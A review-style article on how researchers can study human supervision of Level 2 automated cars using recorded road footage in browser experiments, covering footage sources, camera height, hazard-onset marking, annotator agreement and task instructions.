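# Studying human supervision of self-driving cars with recorded road footage in an online simulator

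## Why researchers use recorded footage to study supervision

The supervisor of a self-driving car sits in the driver's seat while the car steers, accelerates and brakes. They watch the road and the car's behaviour, and must intervene when the car makes a mistake. Millions of cars now need this supervision. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know how well people supervise, how long they can keep it up, and what makes them better or worse at it.

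Studying how people supervise self-driving cars in traffic is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. So some researchers show people recordings of real drives in a web browser and ask them to imagine that an automated system is driving and to respond whenever they would step in. Participants see real streets, and nobody can get hurt. But they cannot steer or brake, and it is not obvious in advance how closely their behavior matches real supervision.

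### The supervisor's job

The field takes its vocabulary from SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of automation. Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver must constantly watch the road. Level 3 lets the driver stop watching under set conditions, but the car may still request a takeover, in which the driver resumes steering or braking. Levels 4 and 5 need no human fallback, and only Level 5 works everywhere. The level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so one car can switch between Level 0 and Level 2 several times in a trip.

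SAE International (2021) states in its chart of driving automation levels that Level 2 drivers "must constantly supervise" and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed. They count as driving even with their feet off the pedals. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of Tesla's manual, describes this work for the best-known Level 2 system. The driver watches traffic, pedestrians, cyclists and the state of the road, takes special care at blind corners and junctions, and takes over by pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pressing a button on it.

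Supervising a self-driving car requires much the same watching as ordinary driving. But a driver acts all the time and knows what he or she is about to do, whereas a supervisor mostly does nothing and has to guess what the car is about to do. A driver who sees a red light a hundred metres ahead starts to brake, while a supervisor has to decide how long to wait to see whether the car will brake. Stepping in early is probably needless, but stepping in late may mean stopping in the middle of the junction. Tesla warns owners never to predict when the system will stop or continue at an intersection, so they are not supposed to rely on their experience with the car to decide.

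The person in the car has a different job at Level 3 than at Level 2. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sums up Level 2 for the public as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, makes the same distinction in *Levels of Automation*, where a Level 2 driver has to be ready "with or without warning". The Alliance also concedes that in rare situations a Level 3 feature may issue no request. Still, the two roles call for different experiments. A Level 3 participant can read a book until a chime sounds, and the researcher times what happens next. A Level 2 participant has to find the problem unaided, which is mostly a matter of looking and judging, and a recording can present that part of the task.

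Research papers do not always distinguish between automation that the driver must monitor and automation that does the monitoring itself. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review by psychologists at Tufts University, groups Levels 1 to 3 as "partially automated driving" and describes the driver's task at all three as monitoring, although its table of the levels assigns monitoring at Level 3 to the system. Anyone using a result from these papers should check what the participants believed their job was.

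### Why watching is hard

People get worse at detecting rare events as a watch goes on. Norman Mackworth documented this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in the 1940s in research on radar operators. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. The review offers two explanations, which may both be true. Concentrating on an undemanding task may use up attention (passive fatigue), or the mind may wander because it has so little to do.

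A driver supervising an automated car can go hours without having to intervene. The review cites a 2019 analysis by Corcoran and colleagues in which a partially automated vehicle on the road needed its driver to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour. Software has improved since, so the gaps may well be longer now.

Situation awareness means knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a driver on a residential street who sees a ball roll out between parked cars infers that children are playing there and expects one to follow. A supervisor who is watching the road but thinking about something else may see the ball without realizing that children are playing there or expecting one to follow.

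The third difficulty is that the automation can make an error without warning the driver, which researchers call a silent failure. Teslas can fail with or without a warning. When the system cannot steer, a chime sounds and the display tells the driver to take over immediately. But Tesla also cautions that in rare cases the car may not slow or stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light, and then the driver's only notice may be the car's own motion. In March 2026 the Associated Press reported that NHTSA was examining nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions, in which the software had failed to alert drivers quickly because the cameras were not detecting hazards. For a driver with only a second or two to act, a late warning is little better than a silent failure.

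### Supervised driving in late 2026

Tesla's system remains at Level 2. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune in late November that the company was rolling out a new version, which still requires a driver to monitor the road. Some owners now drive very little themselves. An Uber driver in San Francisco said he uses the system about 95% of the time, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Other carmakers are following. Walford (2026) noted in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz planned to open a comparable address-to-address system to early users in some Californian cities in December. People often call such systems "Level 2+", but SAE's standard forbids that label, according to the blog Safe Autonomy.

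The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's system in April 2026, and five more EU countries had accepted the Dutch certificate by September (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). Drivers in Europe must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on. Cars with no supervisor on board are also spreading. On 3 September, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial use in Austin (NHTSA, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*). Privately owned self-driving cars, though, still usually have a human supervising them.

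How well that human watches is in dispute. In *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters that NBC News had found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. One owner who sleeps while the car drives told NBC, as quoted by Popa, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." Tesla tries to prevent this with a cabin camera that checks whether the driver is attentive and with escalating warnings. Drivers who get five "strikeouts" for ignoring the warnings lose access to the system for a week. Owners get around the camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves.

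The 43 clips come from an unknown number of trips, so they cannot show how common sleeping at the wheel is, and some owners may have staged theirs. But the clips do suggest that the safeguards can fail. Regulators have reached a similar view by other means. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from the congressman who took up the matter, cites an earlier NHTSA analysis that found that Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, did not sufficiently ensure that drivers stayed attentive. It also criticizes a message that Tesla reportedly shows to drivers whom the car has detected as drowsy, inviting them to "stay focused with FSD". NHTSA has raised a similar concern with Tesla directly.

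Two federal investigations are open, one into 3.2 million cars over poor visibility and another into 2.9 million over traffic violations. The second followed dozens of incidents in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* (2025). In that investigation, NHTSA wants to establish whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. Crash files can show how much time a driver had, but experiments are needed to measure how much time an attentive person needs and how much more a bored one needs.

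### Five ways to study supervision

| Method | Cost | Danger | Control over events | Visual realism | Do the participant's actions have effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public roads | High | Real | Almost none | Complete | Yes |
| Test track | High | Low if staff stage events carefully | Good, for a few events | Real but sparse | Yes |
| Hidden human driver | High | That of the road or track in use | Little on roads, good on tracks | Complete | Sometimes |
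| Rendered simulator | Moderate to high | Simulator sickness only | Very high | Computer graphics | Yes, in the simulated world |
| Recorded footage | Low | None | Only by choosing clips | Real scenes on a flat screen | No |

Public roads offer real driving conditions, but drivers rarely need to intervene. Based on figures from Corcoran and colleagues, collecting 100 interventions would take 15,000 to 25,000 miles, or about 250 to 420 hours at 60 miles an hour, and most of those interventions would be routine. Researchers also cannot ethically make a car run a red light in traffic. *Underload on the Road* tabulates 20 papers on driver vigilance, of which only two used real roads, with 22 and 10 participants. On a test track, researchers can stage failures with a foam car or a dummy as the obstacle, but participants can see that they are on a track, and after the first surprise they expect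 another.

When the automation a researcher wants to study does not exist yet, a hidden human driver can stand in for it. The participant believes that the car is driving itself. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study. It provides real roads and real motion, but it requires a specially converted car and deceiving the participant. The hidden driver also drives like a human, and will not make a machine's odder mistakes unless they have been rehearsed.

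Most studies use rendered simulators, in which computer-generated scenes respond to the controls. A researcher can make a pedestrian step out at the same moment for every participant, and can repeat the event many times without hurting anyone. Hock, Kraus and colleagues (2018), in *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience*, judge that behaviour in simulators predicts real driving to a considerable degree. They also note that running costs and long procedures keep samples small, that 80 to 90% of participants report some symptoms of simulator sickness, and that 5 to 30% feel too ill to finish. Automated driving may make the sickness worse, presumably because people who are not steering cannot anticipate how the car will move. If the people who drop out differ from those who stay, the results will be biased towards people who tolerate simulators well.

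Hock and colleagues class video as a lower-fidelity alternative. That description fits the controls better than the scenery. A dashcam records real low sun, wet tarmac, half-hidden signs and cyclists' behaviour, all of which computer graphics still have to imitate. However, the view is narrow, the participant feels no motion, and the researcher has to find hazards in existing footage instead of scripting them.

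Most such studies use fixed footage, a recording that does not respond to the viewer, so if a participant presses a key to brake, the car on the screen keeps going. The key press therefore measures noticing and deciding, but not the takeover itself. The advantage of fixed footage is that every participant can see the same event frame for frame, whereas two participants in a simulator stop seeing the same scene as soon as one of them brakes. A browser study can also plausibly recruit a thousand people, while the simulator studies in the Tufts review had between 20 and 184 participants.

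### Relative and absolute validity

Results from recorded footage may match those from a real car in the direction of an effect but not in its size. In an invented example, supervisors on a test track take 1.5 seconds to respond to a stopped car when they are fresh and 2.1 seconds after half an hour, while viewers of recorded footage take 0.9 and 1.3 seconds. The footage has relative validity, meaning that it agrees with the road on the direction or order of effects, because people slow down over time in both settings. It lacks absolute validity, meaning that it does not agree on actual values such as seconds or miss rates. Relative validity may be enough for a designer choosing between two warning displays, but a regulator deciding how many seconds of warning a car must give needs absolute validity.

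A simulator can be valid in either sense for one measure but not for another. Researchers could use the same clips to rank road scenes correctly by difficulty and still misjudge how tired people get. They can tell which results hold only by comparing them with results from a track or a road.

### The choices a study requires

A researcher who settles on recorded footage has roughly these decisions to make, and the early ones limit the later ones.

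1. What the study is to find out, and whether the answer needs relative or absolute validity. If it needs reaction times that hold on the road, fixed footage is probably the wrong tool.
2. Which footage to use, from a dashcam or from cameras on the roof, and whether the driving in it can pass for a machine's.
3. What to tell participants. Hock and colleagues advise explaining what the system can and cannot do and what the person is responsible for, and leaving out technical details such as radar, which people interpret differently. People tend to expect automation to be nearly flawless, so the wording matters, and the researcher should publish it.
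4. What participants do when they would intervene: press a key, click on the hazard, or say what they expect to happen next.
5. How long the session lasts, and what share of the clips contain a hazard (the hazard prevalence). Greenlee and colleagues, in a 2018 simulator study, put 15 critical events into a 40-minute drive, a pace that no owner of a working car will meet.
6. Whom to recruit, and whether to record where they look. Students are easy to find but cover a narrow range of age and experience, and people who sign up because they are keen on self-driving cars may be reluctant to interrupt one.
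7. How to score the responses, so that a viewer who spots hazards well does not get the same mark as one who presses the key at everything.
8. Which of the results to check in a moving car, and on what measure.

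## Choosing and preparing dashcam and rooftop footage

The footage determines which mistakes participants can catch. A recording of a careful human driver contains no software errors, even if the researcher presents it as footage from a self-driving car. Researchers can film their own drives, use dashcam clips posted online, collect videos made by owners of automated cars, or use public datasets recorded by cars with rooftop cameras.

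| Source | Who or what is driving | What it over-represents | Rights and bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own drives | Usually a researcher | Uneventful traffic on nearby roads in decent weather | The team owns the film and answers for everyone in shot |
| Dashcam clips posted online | Almost always a person | Crashes and near-misses | The uploader usually holds the copyright, and bystanders have agreed to nothing |
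| Owners' videos of automated cars | Software, until the owner takes over | Striking errors by the car | As for other online clips, and the owner may be in shot too |
| Rooftop datasets | Software or a test driver | Routine city driving | The dataset's licence sets the terms |

### What each source contains

Researchers who film on real roads have a lot of control over the picture but very little over what happens in it. For *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) drove 21.8 miles from their campus in Egham, west of London, and cut the 32-minute recording into eight clips of motorways, A roads, country lanes and residential streets. Half an hour of driving seldom produces a near-miss, so clips like these suit questions about what people notice in ordinary traffic. Collecting hazards takes far more footage. Researchers recorded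 300 clips in and around Dalian over a summer for *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* and kept 35. They filmed only in sunny or cloudy weather, so the results may not hold in rain.

A team that films its own drives can publish the recordings, as Mutzenich and colleagues did, but it also has to consider the privacy of the people it films. British and European data-protection law treats a recognizable face as personal data, and a number plate can count as well. In later filming for the doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) relied on the low resolution of the finished video to keep members of the public unidentifiable, and got permission from the construction workers who directed traffic by hand. Blurring faces is the other common approach, though it can hide whether a pedestrian has seen the car.

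People mostly post dashcam video because something happened. *AUTOPILOT VQA* (2026) tests AI models on more than 600 dashcam clips, of which about 27% show collisions, 11% show near-misses and only 27% show no incident. *CROWD* (2026) instead gathers long stretches of ordinary city driving from online videos, with at least one segment from each of 10,538 localities, and deliberately leaves out crashes and their aftermath. Neither collection reproduces the mix that a driver meets, but a researcher could take hazards from the first kind and quiet stretches from the second.

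Being able to watch a video online does not give researchers the right to copy it. *SAVeD* (Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2025), a collection of social-media videos of cars with driver assistance, publishes links and start and end times instead of the videos themselves, and leaves users to fetch each one under the platform's terms. This keeps the collection within the rules, but if an uploader deletes a video, later researchers cannot repeat the study with the same clips. Writing to uploaders for permission to keep and show a copy is slow, but probably worth it for a set of 40 clips. Crash videos also raise a problem of decency. In one collision described in *SAVeD*, a passenger went to hospital with serious injuries. Ending the clip before the impact respects the people in it and spares participants the sight of the crash.

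Zhai and colleagues searched more than 300,000 videos by keyword and kept 2,119. Of these, 1,040 show collisions, 602 show near-misses, and 477 show the software making an error that the driver then corrected. The last group is the most useful for studying supervision, because each clip contains a real takeover. A collision involving an automated car isn't always that car's fault (in the case with the injured passenger, the other driver was going the wrong way). Viewers also can't always tell whether the software was on. Zhai and colleagues inferred this from the driver's hands and gaze, the captions and the model of car, and dropped clips they were unsure about.

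*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (Xiang, Zhang and Yan, 2025) uses 277 clips from car owners showing smaller mishaps, such as swerving within the lane or braking sharply for no good reason. The paper calls the cars Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor the road throughout, as they do at Level 2. It acknowledges that owners may be more likely to upload the car's mistakes than their own. Clips collected this way are useful for identifying what can go wrong, but counting them doesn't measure how often it happens.

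Developers and researchers collected rooftop datasets to train software. Zhai and colleagues name the Waymo Open Dataset, nuScenes and Argoverse, which they say contain few or no crashes involving automated cars. They also list a Waymo collection of 4,021 near-miss videos, and add that access to company data is often restricted. Developers record some footage with a person driving, so the researcher has to check whether a person or the software was driving in each clip. The Waymo and nuScenes licences allow non-commercial use, which would normally cover a university study. Before editing starts, it is best to ask the dataset's owner whether the licence also allows the team to trim clips, alter them and show them to paid participants in a browser.

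No dataset is likely to have everything a study needs. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) reviewed the available datasets for real footage, hazard and accident times given to a fraction of a second, enough footage before the hazard, comparable clips without a hazard, marks showing where the hazard appeared in the frame, and a licence that permits editing. Six datasets gave both times, but each failed to meet at least one of the other requirements.

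### Human driving passed off as automation

Zhai and colleagues complain that the standard collections of crash footage consist mainly of human-driven cars and views from street cameras. If a researcher shows participants a clip of a human-driven car and tells them that software is in control, they are still watching a human's driving.

In a typical dashcam clip, the danger comes from outside the car, such as a van pulling out or a deer crossing. A Level 2 supervisor has to catch those dangers and also the errors that the car makes on a quiet road. Zhai and colleagues collected errors such as missed traffic signs, sudden braking for no reason, failure to slow in school zones and confusion over snow-covered roads. Of the 277 clips that Xiang and colleagues gathered, 118 show risky lane changes or wrong turns at forks, 85 show unsteady lane keeping, 55 show hard braking for an obstacle and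 19 show traffic violations. Nearly three-quarters of the clips therefore involve trouble with lanes or routes, which a set of hazard clips from human driving would rarely include.

The footage also shows the effects of the human driver's reactions. When the driver brakes for a van, the view dips and the road goes by more slowly, so a participant may respond to the braking instead of the van. If the car then stops in good time, a participant who believes that software is driving has no reason to step in, because the software appears to have handled the van.

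Footage of human driving is adequate for some studies, such as those testing whether people notice a cyclist as quickly at dusk as at noon. But whether a person or a machine was driving matters a great deal in studies of how long people wait before overriding a self-driving car that is slow to act, or how much they trust it after a mistake.

When Xiang and colleagues selected car owners' videos, they accepted only those that showed the steering wheel and central screen as well as the road. A participant watching one may see the owner's hand move towards the wheel, which suggests that the owner is about to take over. Cropping out the hand also removes the screen on which a real supervisor would see the car's warnings.

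### Camera height

A dashcam behind the windscreen sits near the driver's eye level, and a rooftop camera sits well above it. On a flat road, a camera at height *h* sees a point on the road at distance *d* below the horizon by the angle

θ = arctan(*h* / *d*).

A roof camera spreads out the road surface more than a camera at driver's eye height, which makes gaps and lane markings easier to read. From a roof camera at 2.0 m, a point 20 m ahead lies arctan(0.10), or 5.7 degrees, below the horizon. From 1.4 m, roughly a driver's eye height, it lies arctan(0.07), or 4.0 degrees, below. The stretch of road between 20 and 40 m ahead spans 2.8 degrees vertically from the roof camera and 2.0 degrees from the lower one.

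A high camera can make viewers misjudge distance. A point on the road 20 m from a camera 2.0 m up appears 5.7 degrees below the horizon, and a viewer who assumes the 1.4 m eye height of a driver's seat will place it 14 m away. Viewers may also misjudge speed. At 50 km/h a car covers about 9.9 camera heights a second if the camera is 1.4 m up but only 6.9 if it is 2.0 m up, so viewers who judge speed partly by how fast the ground streams past may think the car with the higher camera is moving more slowly. How far people make these errors in practice is unsettled.

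A high camera can also see over obstacles. Suppose a parked car 1.5 m tall has its far edge 8 m ahead. From a height of 1.4 m, a child 1.2 m tall directly behind the car is hidden at any distance. From 2.0 m, the line of sight slopes down over the car's roof, and the child's head becomes visible once the child is about 5 m beyond the car. A participant watching rooftop footage could therefore spot the child before someone in the driver's seat would.

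The best test of camera height is *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (2024), from Ariel University in Israel. In the study, 148 students remotely drove a simulated car along a city route of about a kilometre, once with a camera at 1.4 m and once with a roof camera at 2.0 m, tilted slightly down. The study counterbalanced the order of the two views. The students sat at three monitors with a steering wheel and pedals, and the route contained 12 challenges, such as turning, overtaking and stopping for pedestrians.

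The students finished about 14% faster with the roof view, in a mean of 213 seconds against 246. They were faster on 8 of the 12 challenges, but not at two pedestrian crossings, where everyone had to wait anyway, or on two left turns at junctions, where they had to make sure the way was clear. They also reported less mental demand and frustration with the roof view. The two views did not differ reliably in hard braking, hard steering or collisions, with 20 collisions from the roof and 19 from the driver's position. With so few collisions, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in safety. The students also practiced for about five minutes beforehand, using only the roof view because they already knew the driver's view from ordinary driving, and this may have slightly favored the roof view.

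These students were driving, so the result does not transfer directly to supervision. Much of the gain plausibly came from seeing the kerbs while steering between them, and supervisors do not steer. The higher camera saved no time in waiting and checking, which make up most of a supervisor's job. Researchers studying people in the driver's seat should therefore film from eye height. Mutzenich and colleagues fixed their front camera towards the back of the bonnet, with the bonnet out of shot, and compared the picture with the view from the driver's position. Roof footage makes more sense for studying remote operators, who watch through the car's cameras. In either case, all the clips in a comparison should be filmed from the same height, or camera height will be a hidden difference between conditions.

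### Sound, mirrors and headsets

Mutzenich studies remote operators, who help an automated car from a control room when it gets stuck. Like participants in a browser study, they have to understand a road from video alone. In the 2021 study, ten people watched the eight clips and said aloud what was happening and what would happen next. They moved freely between describing the present and predicting the future, which led the team to doubt the usual view that situation awareness develops one stage at a time.

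Mutzenich and colleagues removed the sound from those clips because some participants might have no working speakers and the road noise seemed to give clues about speed. Mutzenich (2022) then tested the effect of sound in a larger online experiment. Participants watched 16 clips, with or without sound and with or without a rear view in the top left corner, and answered three questions on each about what they had seen, what it meant and what might happen next. The analysis covered 94 people, who got about half the questions right.

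Sound made no measurable difference. The rear view lowered scores slightly, including when Mutzenich counted only answers that participants had given with confidence. But the inset covered part of the road ahead, and none of the questions were about anything behind the car, so participants had no reason to look at it. An inset mirror can therefore distract people from the view ahead, but the experiment did not test whether it helps when the danger comes from behind, as it might before a lane change.

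The null result for sound has similar limits. The microphone on the bonnet picked up a lot of wind, and no question depended on hearing anything. Scores on the one clip with a car horn were higher with sound, as a driver would expect, but this is only anecdotal evidence. Silence is the safer default for most browser studies because researchers can't check participants' speakers very well, but a study of horns, sirens or the car's own chimes needs sound.

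Mutzenich also compared a headset with an ordinary screen. The footage came from a 360-degree camera on the roof of a parked car, in places where an automated vehicle might get stuck, such as a coned-off entrance or a dead end. Participants looked around and chose whether the car should go left, right, forward or back. In the headset, they took 4.65 seconds on average and had a 96% chance of choosing correctly, compared with 5.81 seconds and 92% at the screen.

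Using the mouse may account for some of that second or so, because people at the screen had to drag the picture to look around, while people in the headset could turn their heads. The headset also showed about 90 degrees at once, compared with about 60 on the screen. The car was stationary, so the experiment cannot show how a headset would work for supervising a moving car, where the mismatch between what people see and what they feel is more likely to make them sick. A headset adds little for a forward-facing dashcam clip, because there is nothing to the sides to look at.

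### Marking when a hazard begins

To measure reaction times to a hazard, researchers must first decide when the hazard began. In *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2021) used part of the Road Hazard Stimulus set, a widely used collection of dashcam videos from social media. They defined hazard onset as the first visible deviation of the hazardous object from its normal state, such as the frame in which a car in the next lane starts to drift. They trimmed 163 clips to between two and five seconds, each ending exactly one second after onset. Participants pressed a key to show whether the hazard was on the left or the right.

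Visible cues can make a hazard predictable before its onset. On the residential street from the previous section, the ball is the first visible cue, and the onset comes when the child steps out. In *When do real road hazards become predictable?*, drivers watched excerpts of road video and clicked where they expected a hazard to appear. Their clicks converged as the hazard approached, most sharply between 2 seconds and half a second before the marked onset. Wolfe and colleagues showed the message "too early!" when someone responded more than half a second before onset. Correct early answers still counted, but a participant who had read the cues well could have seen this message. Marking the first cue as well as the onset lets the researcher distinguish early responses based on the cue from lucky guesses.

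Definitions of the hazard window differ between studies. *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns* used a test for taxi drivers in which the window opens when the hazard starts to emerge and closes when braking or swerving could no longer prevent a collision. A closing point like this is useful for studying supervision because a takeover after it would be too late to prevent the collision.

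Automation errors need a different rule, since often no object behaves unusually. If a car fails to stop at a red light, the light may have been red for the whole clip. The onset is then the moment when a competent driver would have started to brake. At 50 km/h, with comfortable braking of 3 m/s², that is about 32 m before the line. With emergency braking of 7 m/s², the car can still stop in time if braking starts about 14 m before the line. The car travels between these two points in 1.3 seconds, and the supervisor has to react within that time. Calculating the onset requires the car's speed, so videos with a legible speedometer are preferable.

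Counting back a fixed time from the crash is an unreliable way to set when a viewer should begin to react. For *BADAS* (2025), ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates watched collisions and marked when they would have begun to act. Across 726 collisions, the median was 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90% of the times fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds. A fixed onset of two seconds before impact would therefore be too early in more than half of these cases and make attentive viewers look slow. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) includes many crashes that unfold within a couple of frames, far faster than a person could react, which makes those clips unsuitable for testing human supervisors.

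### Agreement between annotators

Annotators disagree, and the rule for combining their marks affects the results. Nexar's ten annotators marked when the event happened and when a warning was due. The dataset uses the median mark for the event but the second-latest mark for the warning, because opinions about the warning varied so much. For the same viewers and clips, any reaction time measured from the second-latest mark will be shorter than one measured from the median.

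For yes-or-no labels, researchers usually report kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of clips on which annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Two people who agree on 85% of clips, and would agree on 50% by guessing, have a kappa of 0.70. Xiang and colleagues reached an average of 0.95 on 50 trial videos, but their labels covered things like weather, road type and whether the car had braked sharply. When people judged short excerpts for *Same Clip, Different Moment*, kappa was 0.63. A high figure for weather is no guarantee that annotators agree about danger, so a study should report agreement on the label that its conclusions depend on. For times, the spread in seconds is more informative than a coefficient.

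Removing disputed clips raises agreement and makes scoring easier, but the remaining clips are less ambiguous than real traffic. Two experts on the Dalian test removed clips that were too complicated, had more than one source of danger or might confuse drivers, which left 42 of the 300. Seven more were dropped because agreement on where to stop the clip was below 0.70. Mutzenich dropped 22 of 90 videos because the research team could not agree on the right answer. Since supervisors spend much of their time wondering whether something is a problem, it makes sense to keep some of the disputed clips and analyse them separately.

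Ratings on a scale preserve some of this uncertainty. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024), 48 drivers rated every clip in the Road Hazard Stimulus set from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous), and their ratings spread across the entire scale. The degree of hazard matters because ignoring a moose in the road is a more serious mistake than ignoring a paper bag.

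### Clips without hazards

A test also needs clips without hazards, or a participant could get a perfect score by pressing the key every time. Song and Wolfe count 432 videos with a hazard and 924 without in the Road Hazard Stimulus set (they give the total as 1,376, but these counts add up to 1,356). Having more videos without hazards lets researchers make hazards rare in a test, which changes how many hazards people miss.

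Clips without hazards should look like clips with them. If every hazard comes from a grainy dashcam and every uneventful drive from a sharp rooftop camera, participants will soon learn to answer by picture quality. Choosing both kinds of clip from similar places, road types and times of day helps prevent this. *BADAS* takes some of its hazard-free clips from the first four seconds of crash videos, using only videos in which annotators saw no need to act until at least 4.5 seconds in. These clips have the same camera, road and light as the crash footage that follows. However, no participant should see both parts of the same video, because anyone who recognizes the street will know what is coming.

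The experiment by Xiang and colleagues shows the problem with omitting such clips. They took 40 of their owners' videos and made a second version of each that stopped 0.4 seconds before the mishap, allowing 0.2 seconds to perceive the danger and 0.2 to judge it. Online participants watched one video each. They predicted a mishap in only 61 of the 189 valid responses to the shortened versions, and the researchers concluded that two-thirds of drivers failed to recognize the risk.

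But every shortened clip led up to a mishap, and the team had excluded normal drives from the collection. The 61 may have noticed something real, or a third of viewers may predict trouble even on an uneventful drive. Some of the mishaps may also have shown no sign 0.4 seconds beforehand, so that even a perfect supervisor would have missed them. Including forty ordinary stretches from the same owners' videos, cut to the same length, would have helped a lot in distinguishing these possibilities.

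## Turning a recording into a supervision task

To supervise a recorded car, participants need to believe, or at least imagine, that it is driving itself, and they need a way to intervene. As of December 2026, no published browser platform appears to combine dashcam and rooftop footage in a task of this kind. Anderson, Boutar and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Can Webcam Gaze Constrain Mesa-Objectives in Driving Models?* They recorded more than 20 hours of driving around Durham, North Carolina, with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, and cut the footage into 388 clips of 15 seconds. Forty people watched clips in a browser and pressed the space bar at the start and end of anything they considered hazardous, while the researchers used a webcam to estimate where they were looking.

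Anderson and colleagues tested whether people's gaze could help train hazard-detection software. It didn't help, mainly because the webcam gaze estimates were too coarse. Participants labelled hazards, but were not asked to imagine supervising an automated car or to decide when to take over. Each of the 746 sessions showed one clip, so clips averaged fewer than two viewings, too few to show how often people miss a given hazard. But the code is public, and a team could probably adapt it by rewriting the instructions and adding clips in which the car makes a mistake.

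### Instructions and cover stories

Careless wording in the instructions can lead participants to act as passengers rather than supervisors. In the web-based experiment *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, participants read that the driver of an automated car "does not have to drive under any situation". That suited the experiment, because they imagined driving an ordinary car among automated ones. In a supervision study, the same sentence would give participants a good reason never to press the key.

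In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) made the duty to intervene explicit. They told drivers in a rendered simulator that the automation was still in development and might cause collisions, and added, "You need to intervene when it behaves unsafely." This makes it clear that participants are not just passengers, but it also means they start the drive expecting trouble, whereas an owner whose car has driven well for a month has stopped expecting it.

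Describing the system's limits also changes how much people trust it. In *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) gave one group of drivers an owner's manual and another the manual plus online video training. The video training improved drivers' understanding of when they could switch the automation on, but trust fell in both groups. Researchers measuring trust should therefore describe the limits briefly, use the same words for everyone and take a first trust rating after the instructions.

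If a person was driving when the footage was recorded, telling participants that software is in control deceives them, and an ethics committee will want to know why the study needs the deception. Asking participants to imagine that the car is driving itself avoids this, though some may take the task less seriously. In either case, the researcher should ask participants at the end who or what they thought was driving.

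### Hazards or errors

Studies of ordinary driving usually ask people to look for hazards. *Attentional Differences in a Driving Hazard Perception Task* defined a hazard as something that would make a driver "have to consider taking some kind of action to avoid an accident". A supervisor using this definition would respond to a pedestrian near the kerb even if the car was already slowing down.

Asking participants to watch for the car's errors is closer to the real job, but they then need to know what the car is supposed to do. A car that misses its exit looks normal to someone who doesn't know where it is going. A study using clips of wrong turns, such as those that Xiang and colleagues collected, should therefore show the planned route, for example with an arrow in the corner.

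For most supervision studies, the best instruction is probably to press when you would take over, whatever the reason. It covers a deer in the road as well as a missed red light, and it lets participants judge whether the car is handling the situation. Some participants will take over more readily than others, but real drivers also differ in this way.

### The meaning of a key press

The exact wording of the instruction can shift reaction times by seconds, even among equally attentive participants. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 60 m from a stationary queue. A participant told to press on seeing a hazard may do so immediately. One told to press when a driver would normally start braking will wait until the queue is about 32 m away, two seconds later. In *Time-variant Granger causality analysis for intuitive perception collision risk in driving scenario*, volunteers pressed when they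 considered a collision inevitable. A participant using that criterion would press at about 14 m, the emergency braking distance, 3.3 seconds after the first participant.

Each key should also have only one function. In *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026), participants pressed the space bar both to answer a tone that kept them attentive and to mark danger. If a van pulls out just after the tone, a press could be a response to the tone or the van.

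*DriveStreamBench* (2026), a test for AI models that watch driving video, uses a clearer rule in its human comparison. Its 24 experienced drivers could press once per clip, as soon as they judged that an event such as the car in front braking had begun. They knew that some clips contained no event. Allowing only one press simplifies scoring, but a participant who presses too early cannot respond to the real event. Allowing several presses and recording all of them avoids this problem, and the analysis can still use the first press inside the hazard window.

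### Stopping, cutting or running on

When the participant presses the key, the video can stop, skip ahead or carry on. In the hazard task with the kerb-and-accident definition above, the press ended the clip and the experimenter asked, "what was the hazard?" The answer shows whether the participant had seen the hazard, such as a cyclist, or had pressed in response to something else, such as a passing lorry. Stopping the clip also prevents participants from learning whether they were right. Knowing that might make them more cautious or more relaxed on the next clip.

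If pressing ends the clip, people doing paid tasks online may notice that they can finish the session sooner by pressing early. Showing a blank screen for the rest of the clip's running time removes that incentive.

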